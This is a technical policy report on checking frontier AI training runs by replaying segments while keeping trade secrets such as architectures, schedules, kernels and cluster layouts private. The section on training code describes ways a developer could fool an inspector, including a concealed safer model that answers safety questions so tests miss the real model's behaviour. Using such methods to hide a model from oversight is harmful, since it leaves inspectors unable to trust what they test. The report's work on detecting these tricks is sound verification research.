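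Architecture also affects how much computation and memory a model needs to run. With a text of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that DeepSeek's previous model needed, and 10% of the memory for storing information about earlier text. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company reports cutting that memory to about a quarter of V4-Flash's.

A rival who reads a finished step function also benefits from experiments that it does not describe. When the Qwen team removed information about word position from the layers with ordinary attention, the model looked just as good during pretraining, but after the later training stages it was much more likely to write without stopping. A rival who copied the final design, which keeps that information, would avoid the problem.

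Some developers publish these details and others keep them secret. OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its architecture, size or training method, citing competition and safety. The Chinese company Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active for each token, and two kinds of attention, one used in 69 layers and the other in 24, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). The public designs have much in common. DeepSeek and Qwen both widened the main path between layers to four parallel streams and added large tables of short word sequences that the chips can fetch from ordinary memory. DeepSeek, Moonshot and the developers of GLM 5 all found that Muon works better when applied to each attention head separately. A closed developer's step function may therefore contain much that its rivals already know, but outsiders can't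 tell how much.

### Guessing a schedule from a few segments

A schedule gives a setting's value at each training step. Developers schedule the learning rate, and often the batch size, the length of the text sequences, the loss weights and the data mix. A segment of 1,000 steps from a run of 1 million shows 0.1% of each schedule.

That may be enough to work out the rest, because many schedules follow simple formulas. One example comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the complete recipes for six models. For the smallest, the learning rate rises for 3,000 steps and then falls along a cosine curve until step 600,000:

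η(t) = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · ½ · [1 + cos(π (t − 3,000) / 597,000)]

The learning rate has a peak η_max of 0.0008 and a floor η_min of 0.00008. Suppose an inspector who does not know these values replays segments that start at steps 150,000, 450,000 and 540,000. The packages contain learning rates of 0.0006976, 0.0001864 and 0.0000978. The inspector guesses that the curve is a cosine over 600,000 steps and ignores the warm-up. From the first two rates, the inspector calculates a peak of about 0.000803 and a floor of about 0.000081.

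This curve predicts a rate of 0.000098 at step 540,000, which matches the third segment. A straight line through the first two points would have predicted 0.000033. From three segments, or half a percent of the steps, the inspector has recovered the whole curve to within about 1%. One segment could be enough if the inspector were confident that the schedule was a cosine. The rate falls from 0.0006976 to 0.0006962 during the first segment, and those two exact numbers determine the two unknowns.

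Other published schedules have flat stretches and sudden changes. NVIDIA's schedule for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) holds the learning rate steady for most of the run.

| Run | Learning rate | Other changes during the run |
|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon, smallest model | Cosine from 0.0008 to 0.00008 over 600,000 steps | None in the published pretraining recipe |
| K2-Horizon, largest model | Flat at 0.00014 for 450,000 steps, with a second warm-up at step 210,000 | New data mix at step 210,000 |
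| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Peak of 0.00025, falling to 0.0000025 over the last 5 of 20 trillion tokens | Data chosen for diversity, later for quality |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Flat at 0.00026 to 28 trillion tokens, cosine to 0.000026 at 40 trillion, then flat to 45 trillion | Sequences lengthened from 64,000 to 1 million tokens at 34 trillion; image-reading part trained from 28 trillion |

A segment from a stretch where the learning rate is constant shows the current rate but not when it will change. For the DeepSeek run, ten random segments have about a 79% chance of including at least two from the cosine decay. The learning rates at the start and end of those two segments would let the inspector calculate when the decay began. The inspector could not calculate when the run switched to longer sequences this way, because nothing in the earlier steps leads up to the switch. Ten random segments would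 only narrow its timing to a window of about 8 trillion tokens on average.

Settings can also give each other away. For four of its models, the K2-Horizon team chose the weight decay λ so that this quantity stayed between 2.6 and 2.9:

√(B · T / N) / (η · λ · T)

B is the number of tokens per batch, T the number of steps, N the number of weights active for each token, and η the peak learning rate. An inspector who knew the developer's rule could read every value except T from one step and then solve for T. With the middle value of 2.75, the estimates for all four models fall within 11% of the true 1.1 million steps. But for the team's largest model, the same calculation gives 1.8 million steps, four times the real number. The calculation is a useful clue only if the developer follows the rule consistently.

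### What a learning rate saves a rival

A rival who steals a learning rate saves little computation. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the developers predicted the best rate for a model of 155 billion weights from small trial runs, which took about 1% as much computation as the full run. The K2-Horizon team found that the best rate falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of active weights, and anyone can now apply that rule.

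Copying a schedule can be a mistake. DeepSeek raised the batch size gradually for V4, but the Qwen team found that a gradual increase with Qwen's new design took 18.8% more steps and gave no better result. DeepSeek kept the batch size fixed for V4.1-Flash. The best hyperparameter values depend on the architecture and the optimizer, so a schedule is most useful to a rival who also has the step function, as an inspector with a full replay package would.

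### Leaving later settings unopened

The developer can hide the settings for unsampled steps with the same kind of hash tree that protects the batches. Salts matter even more here, because without them an inspector could hash each of the few plausible learning rates and see which one matches.

The package should then contain a list of numbers for the segment instead of the developer's usual configuration file, because one line in that file, such as "cosine, 600,000 steps, floor 10%", would disclose the entire curve. The commitment cannot prevent the guessing described above. It works best for settings that change abruptly, such as the data mix or the sequence length.

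To check a cap on total computation, the inspector's machine still needs the number of steps and the batch sizes and sequence lengths for the whole run, but not the learning rates.

### Training code that does not train

So far, verification has been compatible with secrecy, because the replay needs only the code and settings for one segment. But the inspector also has a reason to examine the code closely, because the replay runs the developer's own step function, and a match shows only that this function turns one checkpoint into the next.

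Baker and colleagues describe how a developer could deceive an inspector who replays the training. The developer could submit training code that ignores the gradient and overwrites the weights with precomputed values hidden in the data, and the replay would match perfectly. The code could also contain a second, safer model that answers whenever a question concerns safety, so tests of the declared model would miss what the real one does.

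The size of the data limits the overwriting trick for very large models. In the hypothetical run with 1 trillion weights, a segment's 48 GB of batches amount to about 0.4 bits per weight, far too little to hold an arbitrary new checkpoint exactly. In Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run, the batches take up three times as much space as the weights, so the trick could work there.

As a defence, Baker and colleagues propose that the code must divide into parts with the structure of gradient descent:

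W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i)

g_i = ∇_W L(f_{W_i}(X_i))

Here f is the model with weights W_i, X_i is the batch, L is the loss and g_i is the gradient. The update rule u turns the current and earlier gradients into a change in the weights. The rule must be simple, for example short enough to write in fewer than 10,000 characters of Python. That is enough for common optimizers, since DeepSeek's published outline of Muon takes only nine lines.

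The inspector's software would connect the parts and give each one only what it needs. The update rule would have no access to the batch, so it could not load weights hidden there. The software could also replace the developer's gradient code with a version known to be correct.

A determined cheat could still fake training while following the equations. Suppose the loss function decodes a set of target weights V from the batch and returns ½‖W − V‖², half the squared distance between the current weights W and V. Its gradient is W − V, so one update with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to V. This is gradient descent in form, but the model learns nothing from the data. Baker and colleagues mention an attack of this type and suggest checking whether the gradients from different steps are suspiciously similar. They expect the random starting weights, the random data order and the memorisation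 test to help too. They have not tested the factoring requirement, and they warn that new attacks may get around checks of this kind.

### What the checker has to see

Most of the requirement can be enforced by running the code, without anyone reading it.

| Check | What the checker handles | Must someone read the code? |
|---|---|---|
| The update rule sees only what it needs | The inputs to each part | No, the software isolates the parts |
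| The update rule is simple | Its source code | Yes, but it is short |
| The gradient is correct | The model and loss, run with a trusted gradient program | No |
| The model and loss contain no hidden model or target weights | Their full source code | Yes, a person or an AI model |
| The developer's fast code does the same work | Outputs of both versions | No |

The last check is there because code divided this way may run more slowly. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers submit a second version that runs at the original speed, which the inspector needs to estimate how much computation the run used.

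An inspector who reads the model and loss code learns the architecture, the most sensitive part of the step function. Baker and colleagues suggest having an AI model that is good at analysing code read it instead. The AI model could run inside the sealed machine and report only whether it found anything suspicious. Both sides would have to trust it, and Scher and Thiergart caution that such uses of AI depend on favourable progress in the technology. The inspector may want to keep the AI model's weights secret so that the developer cannot practise evading it. The task is easier than finding every hidden behaviour in a program, because the AI model only has to establish that the code behaved properly on the declared data.

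### Where real training code departs from the equations

Baker and colleagues call their equations slightly simplified, and the open models show two places where they would need extending. DeepSeek's version of Muon, like the version of Adam in most large runs, includes weight decay, so the update depends on the weights as well as the gradients. DeepSeek also adjusts the router after each step using the number of tokens each expert received, which is not a gradient. Both changes are small, and the inspector could allow them as standard exceptions.

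DeepSeek's remedy for instability is harder to replay. When the loss jumps, the training program goes back a short way and repeats the steps in a different mode, in which the router's choices come from an older version of the weights. A replay that begins in this mode needs either the stored choices or the older weights. The developer also has to record when the mode was on. Unlike a cosine schedule, those times follow no formula, so an inspector who saw a few segments could not work out the rest.

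Some developers also average several checkpoints between stages of training. The K2-Horizon team began the next stage of its largest model from the average of four checkpoints spaced 1,500 steps apart. No gradient step connects the last pretraining checkpoint to that average, so a simple hash comparison would fail here even for an honest developer. To check the averaging, the inspector's machine would have to load all four checkpoints, about 3 TB at two bytes per weight, each a nearly finished base model.

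## Must custom kernels and the parallel layout be disclosed?

Even if a replay package has the right weights, batches and settings, the replay may not match the original bit for bit, because the inspector's chips may add the same numbers in a different order. The kernels and the parallel layout determine most of that order. Developers have reasons to withhold both, because they write some of their own kernels to get more work out of expensive chips, and the layout reveals a good deal about the cluster.

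### Why the order of additions changes the result

A 32-bit floating-point number, a common format for long sums in training, keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, consecutive numbers in this format are 8 apart. If a chip adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000, it gets 0, because the first sum rounds back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts 100,000,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

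Matrix multiplications and gradients involve long sums, which the hardware splits into parts and computes in parallel. Suppose the sum is 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 + 1, whose exact value is 2.

| How the chips divide the work | Partial sums | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One chip adds from left to right | 100,000,000, then 0 | 1 |
| One chip takes the first two numbers, another the last two | 100,000,000 and −100,000,000 | 0 |
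| Two chips take alternate numbers | 0 and 2 | 2 |

The terms of a real gradient seldom differ this much in size, so most discrepancies appear only in the last few digits, but they build up over many steps. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained an image classifier with 23 million weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and switching on the software's deterministic settings. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical models, but the models differed between types, with accuracies from 89.9% to 90.7%.

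### What sets the order

A GPU runs a kernel on thousands of threads in parallel. The kernel divides a matrix multiplication into blocks, and the fastest division depends on the number and size of the GPU's computing units, which vary by model. Some kernels let each thread add its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of addition then depends on timing, so two runs on the same chip can give different results.

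The training software also has several kernels for the same operation. It picks one according to the shape of the matrices, the hardware and sometimes a timing test (Rhyner, Gao et al., *CertiSum*, 2026). Different kernels can do the arithmetic in a different order.

The compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions, also chooses whether the chip calculates a × b + c with one instruction that rounds once or with two that each round. With three significant decimal digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 is 0.0088 if the chip rounds once, but 0.01 if it first rounds the product to 5.61.

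The parallel layout sets the order of additions across GPUs. When each GPU handles part of the batch, it sums the gradients for that part, which gives one partial sum per GPU. When several GPUs share a single matrix multiplication, they also split its sums. A communication library then chooses the order in which the GPUs combine their partial sums, based on message size, the number of GPUs and the network's shape.

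Rhyner and colleagues measured how many of an 8-billion-weight model's predicted tokens changed when the model was split across four GPUs instead of two. The new layout changed 18 times as many tokens with a 4-bit number format as with the usual 16-bit format. Developers are adopting such small formats to save computation, so the layout is likely to matter more in future runs.

An exact match therefore seems to require the same type of chip, the compiled kernels, a record of which kernel ran for each operation, the communication software and the parallel layout.

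### Using the developer's own kernels

Even with all of these, a replay matches only if the developer's kernels give the same result every time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company's kernels do so throughout pretraining, later training and text generation. DeepSeek wanted this for its own debugging, so that when the loss suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the step exactly and look for the cause. The company describes the slowdown as minimal.

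Deterministic execution slows some systems far more than others. According to *DASH* (2026), switching on the deterministic mode of a standard attention kernel can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. A better schedule for the additions made the kernel's backward pass, which computes the gradients, up to 1.28 times faster. Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training software. That mode reproduces a result only on the same chips with the same parallel layout, so an inspector would need both.

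Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, rewrote kernels so that a model's answer does not depend on which other requests the chip is processing. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model in which all the outputs were identical. This work covered text generation but not the backward pass. Later papers report very different overheads for these kernels, partly because some measure only matrix multiplication.

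The inspector's machine needs these kernels only as binaries, the machine instructions that the compiler produces, so the developer can leave out the source code, the engineers' comments and the design documents. Binaries are also more reliable than source code for getting a bitwise match, because the inspector's compiler might combine multiplications and additions differently from the developer's.

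An expert can still study a binary. Standard tools list its instructions, which show how the kernel divides up the matrices and moves data around the chip, and these decisions account for much of its speed. An expert can also infer some of how a kernel calculates from its inputs and outputs alone. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) includes a black-box reconstruction of this kind. Withholding the source therefore makes copying slower and more expensive but does not prevent it.

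The developer could also run its kernels on a machine the inspector cannot look into. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes an isolated copy of the developer's system, with the same hardware and software. A device on the copy's network connection lets in only the inputs and compares the outputs with the declared ones. Because the copy runs the developer's own software, the inspector doesn't fully trust it and repeats some of the work approximately on a separate machine. Cankaya's team has simulated a monitoring device for the developer's servers but has not built the full setup.

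### Replaying with different kernels

Other methods let the inspector use different kernels or chips. They differ in what the developer still has to disclose and in how much researchers have tested them.

| Method | Developer's kernels | Same type of chip | Parallel layout | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record the developer's rounding | Not needed | Not needed | Not studied | GPT-2 fine-tuning on single GPUs |
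| Shared library with a fixed order | Replaced by the library | Not needed | Needed | Full training run of Open-1B |
| Exact sums | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | 200 steps of an 8-billion-weight model |
| Emulate the developer's GPU | Order of additions needed | Not needed | Needed if it affects the order | Text generation only |
| Accept a tolerance | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Small models |

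Srivastava and colleagues use a log of how the developer's chips rounded to make the inspector's results match the developer's. Both the developer and the inspector calculate in 64-bit numbers, where differences between chips affect only the last digits, and then round each layer's result to 32 bits. This removes most differences but fails when a value lies almost halfway between two 32-bit numbers. To use whole numbers as an example, the developer's chip might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the inspector's gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The log shows that the developer's chip rounded down, so the inspector uses 2 as well.

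The log marks values very close to a whole number "ignore" so that the inspector doesn't copy the developer's rounding direction. If the developer gets 2.0001 and the inspector gets 1.9999, both round to 2, but copying "down" would make the inspector round to 1.

With the log, each pair of the three GPU types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the audit 1.3 to 1.7 times. The inspector had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the developer cannot tell in advance which ones, so the log covers every layer's output.

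The log is the main obstacle at larger scale. For GPT-2, it took up about 20 MB per 512-token step. If the log grew in proportion to the number of tokens, one step of the hypothetical run would need about 625 GB, and a 1,000-step segment about 625 TB, some 50 times the size of the training state. The real figure would be higher, because a larger model calculates more values per token. The log also gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to choose how some values round. Srivastava and colleagues leave training across several GPUs to future work.

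*Verde* (2025) describes a way to settle disputes between contractors who have run the same training, and relies on RepOps, the library later used to train Open-1B. RepOps gets identical results from different chips by adding numbers in one fixed order. It also always multiplies and adds in separate instructions, and sets numbers extremely close to zero to zero on every chip because Apple's GPUs do so.

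*OPEN-1B* reports that a real training run on 48 GPUs was 5.2 times slower with the library than with standard software. On a single machine with eight GPUs, training was 6.8 times slower. The model's 8-bit arithmetic reduced the slowdown. In the usual 16-bit format, the slowdown on eight GPUs was 12.2 times.

The slowdown applies to the developer's whole run, because the original training has to use the library too. Few frontier developers would accept a fivefold slowdown, so the approach depends on much faster kernels. RepOps is also proprietary to one company, Gensyn, and rival states would probably want to examine the source code of any library they agreed to share.

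Rhyner and colleagues add the numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the earlier example, every order would give 2 if the chip kept 28 binary digits, because no partial sum could need more. The 4-bit format they use makes exact sums practical. Its numbers can take only a few values, such as 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 6, multiplied by a scale that 32 neighbouring numbers share, so their products are whole-number multiples of a small common unit.

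Before accepting a fast 32-bit sum, their program checks that the absolute values of all its terms, counted in that unit, add up to less than 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million. If so, every partial sum fits in 24 binary digits and no order of addition can cause rounding. On ordinary web text, 24 digits were enough for 99.2% of the matrix-multiplication results. The program uses slower, exact kernels to recalculate any result that fails the check. It uses those kernels from the start for attention and nearly all weight gradients, where the check seldom succeeds.

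An AMD GPU and an NVIDIA GPU produced identical training states over 200 steps. Changing the parallel layout on the AMD chips did not alter any bits either. For three models of 8 to 14 billion weights, the exact sums increased the time per step by 12% to 61% with larger inputs and by 15% to 77% with smaller ones. Even with this added time, training on the larger inputs was faster than in the 16-bit format.

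Using exact sums is the most promising route for a developer who wants to keep both its kernels and its layout secret, because the inspector could write independent kernels and still expect a bitwise match. But the developer has to use exact sums from the start, and the method covers only one number format. Nobody has reported using it across thousands of chips.

An inspector could also imitate the rounding of the developer's GPU in software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) did this for several NVIDIA GPU models and reproduced their text generation bit for bit without using identical hardware. The emulator copies the chip's quirks as well as its order of additions. For one mathematical function, it uses a 4 GB table of the chip's output for every possible 32-bit input.

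Emulation still requires knowing which kernel ran. Cankaya used query functions in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's proprietary matrix library, to catalogue which kernel the library chooses for each matrix shape. A developer's private kernels would need a similar description. The developer could supply the order of additions without the code, but that order would reveal some of the design work that makes the kernels fast.

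Emulation replaces only the hardware. The method also requires kernels that do not add results in order of arrival, and many attention kernels add them that way when calculating gradients. Cankaya tested text generation, where this problem is easier to avoid. Software emulation is probably also much slower than running on a GPU, which would matter more for a 1,000-step training segment than for a few sampled answers.

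The developer can keep its kernels and parallel layout secret without changing how it trains if the inspector accepts differences in the final weights that are small relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The inspector needs a correct implementation of the training step that runs on the available chips and uses the developer's number formats.

Random numbers are an exception, because one seed yields a different random sequence on each kind of chip (*OPEN-1B*). If the developer uses dropout, the replay would diverge quickly unless the package includes the developer's random number generator or the numbers it produced. Srivastava and colleagues had to write their own dropout code for this reason.

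A tolerance match may work less well with the newest number formats. Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of two and four GPUs suggests that honest replays will differ more in 4-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic. They measured predictions and loss instead of the distance between weights, so their result doesn't show how much wider the tolerance would have to be.

### What the layout reveals about the cluster

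A shared library lets the inspector use different chips, but the computation must still follow the original parallel layout. To repeat one step of Open-1B on a single device, the inspector must know that the run used six machines of eight GPUs and that each GPU usually processed six small portions of the batch per step. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so one GPU of the same type would need up to 22 minutes to do the work of all 48.

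In a frontier run, these few numbers would be much more sensitive. Suppose the layout for the hypothetical model has 512 copies, each spread over 64 chips. The cluster then has at least 32,768 chips. Dividing the 12 TB training state among 64 chips gives about 188 GB each, so unless the developer keeps part of the state elsewhere, each chip must have more memory than that. This would rule out NVIDIA's H100, for example, which has 80 GB.

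If the inspector also knows that a step takes ten seconds, perhaps from checkpoint timestamps, they can use the layout to estimate the chips' speed. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, if the model uses all its weights for every token. For 1 trillion weights and a batch of 16 million tokens, that is 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per step, or about 290 trillion per second for each chip. The chip must be capable of at least this speed. If the inspector knows the chip's advertised maximum speed, dividing the estimate by that maximum shows how efficiently the developer's software uses the chip.

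An inspector can also infer something about the interconnect, the network between chips, from the layout. GPUs that split a single matrix multiplication must exchange partial results within every layer, which is practical only over very fast links, whereas GPUs that process different parts of the batch can wait until the end of a step to exchange results. If the developer splits multiplications across groups of 64 chips, fast links probably connect at least that many.

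An inspector checking a limit on computation may need to know the number and type of chips anyway, in which case the layout reveals little more. That information isn't needed just to check whether the model trained on the declared data. For a government that wants to hide how many advanced chips it has, the layout could be more sensitive than the kernels.

A developer can hide the real layout by fixing, before the run, an order of additions that doesn't depend on the cluster. Suppose a sum has eight parts and the rule is to add neighbours in pairs, then add those totals in pairs, then add the last two. The result is the same whether two chips handle four parts each or four chips handle two each, so the inspector needs only the rule. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) applies this idea to text generation when several GPUs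 share each matrix multiplication. Rhyner and colleagues list its overhead as 22% to 63%.

The rule works best when the number of chips is a power of two. In Open-1B's communication test, four machines took 1.6 times as long to combine gradients in a fixed order as with NVIDIA's standard library. Six machines took 3.5 times as long because the program needed extra rounds of communication.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

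Companies already treat the software that runs large AI clusters as a trade secret, and a US criminal case shows a court may agree. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently in its data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied their contents into a notes application and saved them as PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

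During that time, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. By the end of May 2023, he had also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI clusters. A document he sent to colleagues said of Google's system, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

The indictment divides the material into seven categories, including the designs of Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines and a custom network card. Two categories especially close to the software discussed here cover design documents for the programs that let chips exchange data and that assign groups of chips to different jobs. None of the categories covers a model's weights or training data.

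A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

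On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The fine was $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), but $2,500 according to Miller (2026) of the legal news service MLex. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

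The short sentence and modest restitution do not show what the files would have been worth to a competitor. Ding also took more explanatory material than a replay requires. Design documents describe how a system works and often why its engineers built it that way. An inspector's machine would need only compiled software and a description of the layout, and a rival who obtained these would have to reconstruct the rest.

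## Which items are worth the most, and to whom?

Most frontier training secrets, like Google's files in the Ding case, have no market price. The main exception is training environments, which developers buy from suppliers. Ranking the items in a replay package therefore means relying on RAND's framework for algorithmic insights, a few estimates of how much computation better algorithms save, and remarks by people who own the secrets.

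### RAND's six properties

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight by its size, access, medium, observability, transferability and shelf life. These properties affect how hard the insight is to protect. Size ranges from a trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a training system of tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is how many people need the insight for their work. Medium is where the insight exists, such as in a document, source code or a researcher's memory. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the finished product.

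An insight's transferability and shelf life affect how much a thief would want it. A transferable insight also works for other models, chips or tasks. An insight's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or someone else discovers it.

The framework draws on published work and on discussions with 20 experts in AI research and security about what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defences would help. Ten of the experts met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part separately. The study does not price particular insights.

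RAND does not rate the items in a replay package. The ratings in this table come from applying the six properties to the hypothetical 1-trillion-weight run, and the entries for access and shelf life are mostly judgement. RAND's definition of an insight excludes weights and raw data, but the properties can describe them too.

| Item | Size | Access | Medium | Observability | Transferability | Shelf life |
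|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4 TB | Few people need a copy | Servers | Behaviour only | Low, one model | Until rivals have a better model |
| Optimizer state | 8 TB | Training software | Servers | None | None outside the run | Until the run ends |
| Batches and data mixture | 48 GB per segment; the mixture fits on a page | Data and training teams | Data stores, filtering code | Low, some memorised text | High | Several generations of models |
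| Late rollouts | About 120 MB per batch | Reinforcement-learning team | Data stores | Partial, from a public model's answers | High | Until the next strong model |
| Environments and graders | Varies widely | Reinforcement-learning team, suppliers | Code | Low | High | Until models master the tasks |
| Architecture, loss and update rule | A few pages | Many engineers | Code, documents, memory | Partial, from speed and price | High | Months to years |
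| Hyperparameter schedules | A few lines | Training team | Settings files, memory | Low | Low without the matching architecture | One or two generations |
| Kernels | Megabytes | Performance engineers | Source and compiled code | Low, speed only | Low, tied to a type of chip | Until the next type of chip |
| Parallel layout | A few numbers | Infrastructure team | Settings files | Partial, from the size of the data centre | Low | Until the next cluster |

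The optimizer state is the largest item and the least attractive to a thief. The architecture and the data mixture each fit on a few pages and can improve many later models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend.

An insight such as a training recipe may exist in the code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, so a thief can get it by hacking a server, stealing a file or talking to a developer. A replay puts another copy on the inspector's machine.

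### Weights first or insights first?

The argument for ranking the weights first is that a thief could use them immediately. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls them the end product of a developer's entire investment and warns that a rival state could use stolen weights to erase years of technological lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the same report, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025.

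A thief could use the weights without a frontier cluster. At one byte per weight, the hypothetical model takes up 1 TB. Two servers with eight H100 chips each have 1.28 TB of chip memory together, enough to run the model for a small team.

Stolen weights lose value quickly, however. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that stealing a model saves the thief the cost of training an equally good one, and that this cost falls about fourfold a year as algorithms and chips improve. A model that would cost $400 million to reproduce when stolen would cost about $100 million a year later and $25 million after two years. The thief would also have to pay for the computation to run the model, which matters to a company that wants to serve as many chatbot users as the leading companies do, but much less to an intelligence agency with a few hundred users.

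The case for ranking insights first is that a thief can reuse them in every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. Someone who stole it before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards.

A thief who couldn't apply such an insight could still sell it to someone who could. RAND doesn't choose between the two rankings. It suggests that a company might defend its weights against leading state hackers and its insights only against ordinary criminals, if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

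The choice matters less for a replay package, because a thief who got the whole package would have both. The weights come with code that runs them, and the architecture, update rule, settings and kernels already work together, which should reduce the engineering skill the thief needs. The thief would still need the chips, and would have only a small part of the training data.

### What better algorithms save

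RAND's main evidence that insights are valuable is that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a yearly gain of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 times, which RAND rounds to three. A developer that stole a year of a rival's progress could therefore get about as much from one chip as it previously got from three.

Other estimates are similar. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses Meta's Llama models as a reference and estimates gains of four to eight times a year, with ranges from no gain to tenfold. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) estimate in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* that progress shared across the industry multiplied the effect of computation by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

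These are averages over the whole field, so they don't show what one secret is worth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes, both published. One was the switch from an older design that read text one word at a time to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was the discovery that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little data. Both changes save more computation in larger runs, so the threefold figure probably overstates what a small developer would gain.

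Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the secrets themselves. They compared the scores of 809 language models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with the computation used to train them. They then estimated how much of the difference in scores that computation didn't explain depended on which company had built the model.

The study found that some companies get more out of the same computation than others. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much as small developers did, and Microsoft, which made mostly small models, got about 60 times as much. But for the best models of each period, the amount of computation accounted for 80% to 90% of performance. These results suggest that secrets help most in building cheap, efficient models and least in overtaking the leader.

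This result has three limitations. The company effect is whatever remains after accounting for computation and release date, so it includes good data and distillation as well as clever algorithms. The calculation also assumes that an improvement multiplies computation by the same factor at every scale, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* disputes. And most of the models predate the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Within companies, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from their computation as models at the 10th. Some of these models may have had specialised purposes, but a company's secrets evidently do not guarantee an efficient model.

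RAND cites DeepSeek as an example of a company that made up for having fewer chips with better algorithms. The $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for training V3 covered only the final run, and analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. DeepSeek therefore already had much of what a thief would need to benefit from a stolen insight.

The best-known estimate of a single secret's value comes from the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei said the industry's algorithmic secrets include "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He was asking the US government to help protect AI companies from industrial espionage, especially by China, and he gave no example or calculation.

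The figure is plausible for a large developer. A change that saves 10% of the computation in a $1 billion run is worth $100 million, and it may save as much again in the next run. For a developer whose runs cost $10 million, the same change is worth $1 million. The companies with the most computation therefore have the most to gain from each other's insights.

### Why size is a poor guide to sensitivity

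Limits on outgoing data protect large files much better than short recipes, because large files take longer to leak. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that metal enclosures, filters, jammers and inspections could limit hidden communication through radio, sound, power cables and cooling water to a few kilobits per second in total.

The limit depends on a formula from information theory. The highest rate C at which a channel can carry information is

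C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. To hold a band of 1 gigahertz to 1 kilobit per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the hidden signal. Shielding weakens the signal and jamming adds noise.

The equipment is estimated to cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, not counting guards or the servers that inspectors would destroy to look for hidden devices. The estimate comes from a three-week literature study, which recommends building and attacking a prototype before anyone relies on the design. The study considers a data centre whose owner is trying to smuggle information past an inspector. In a replay, the developer would instead worry that the inspector's machine might leak information, but the same physical limits apply.

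The table shows how long each item in the hypothetical run would take to leak at 1 kilobit per second. It uses assumed sizes for the kernels, the recipe and the list of data shares.

| Item | Size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, rounded to 1 byte each | 1 TB | About 250 years |
| Batches for a 1,000-step segment | 48 GB | About 12 years |
| One late batch of rollouts | 120 MB | 11 days |
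| Compiled kernels | 10 MB | 22 hours |
| Recipe with the architecture, loss, update rule and settings | 10 KB | 80 seconds |
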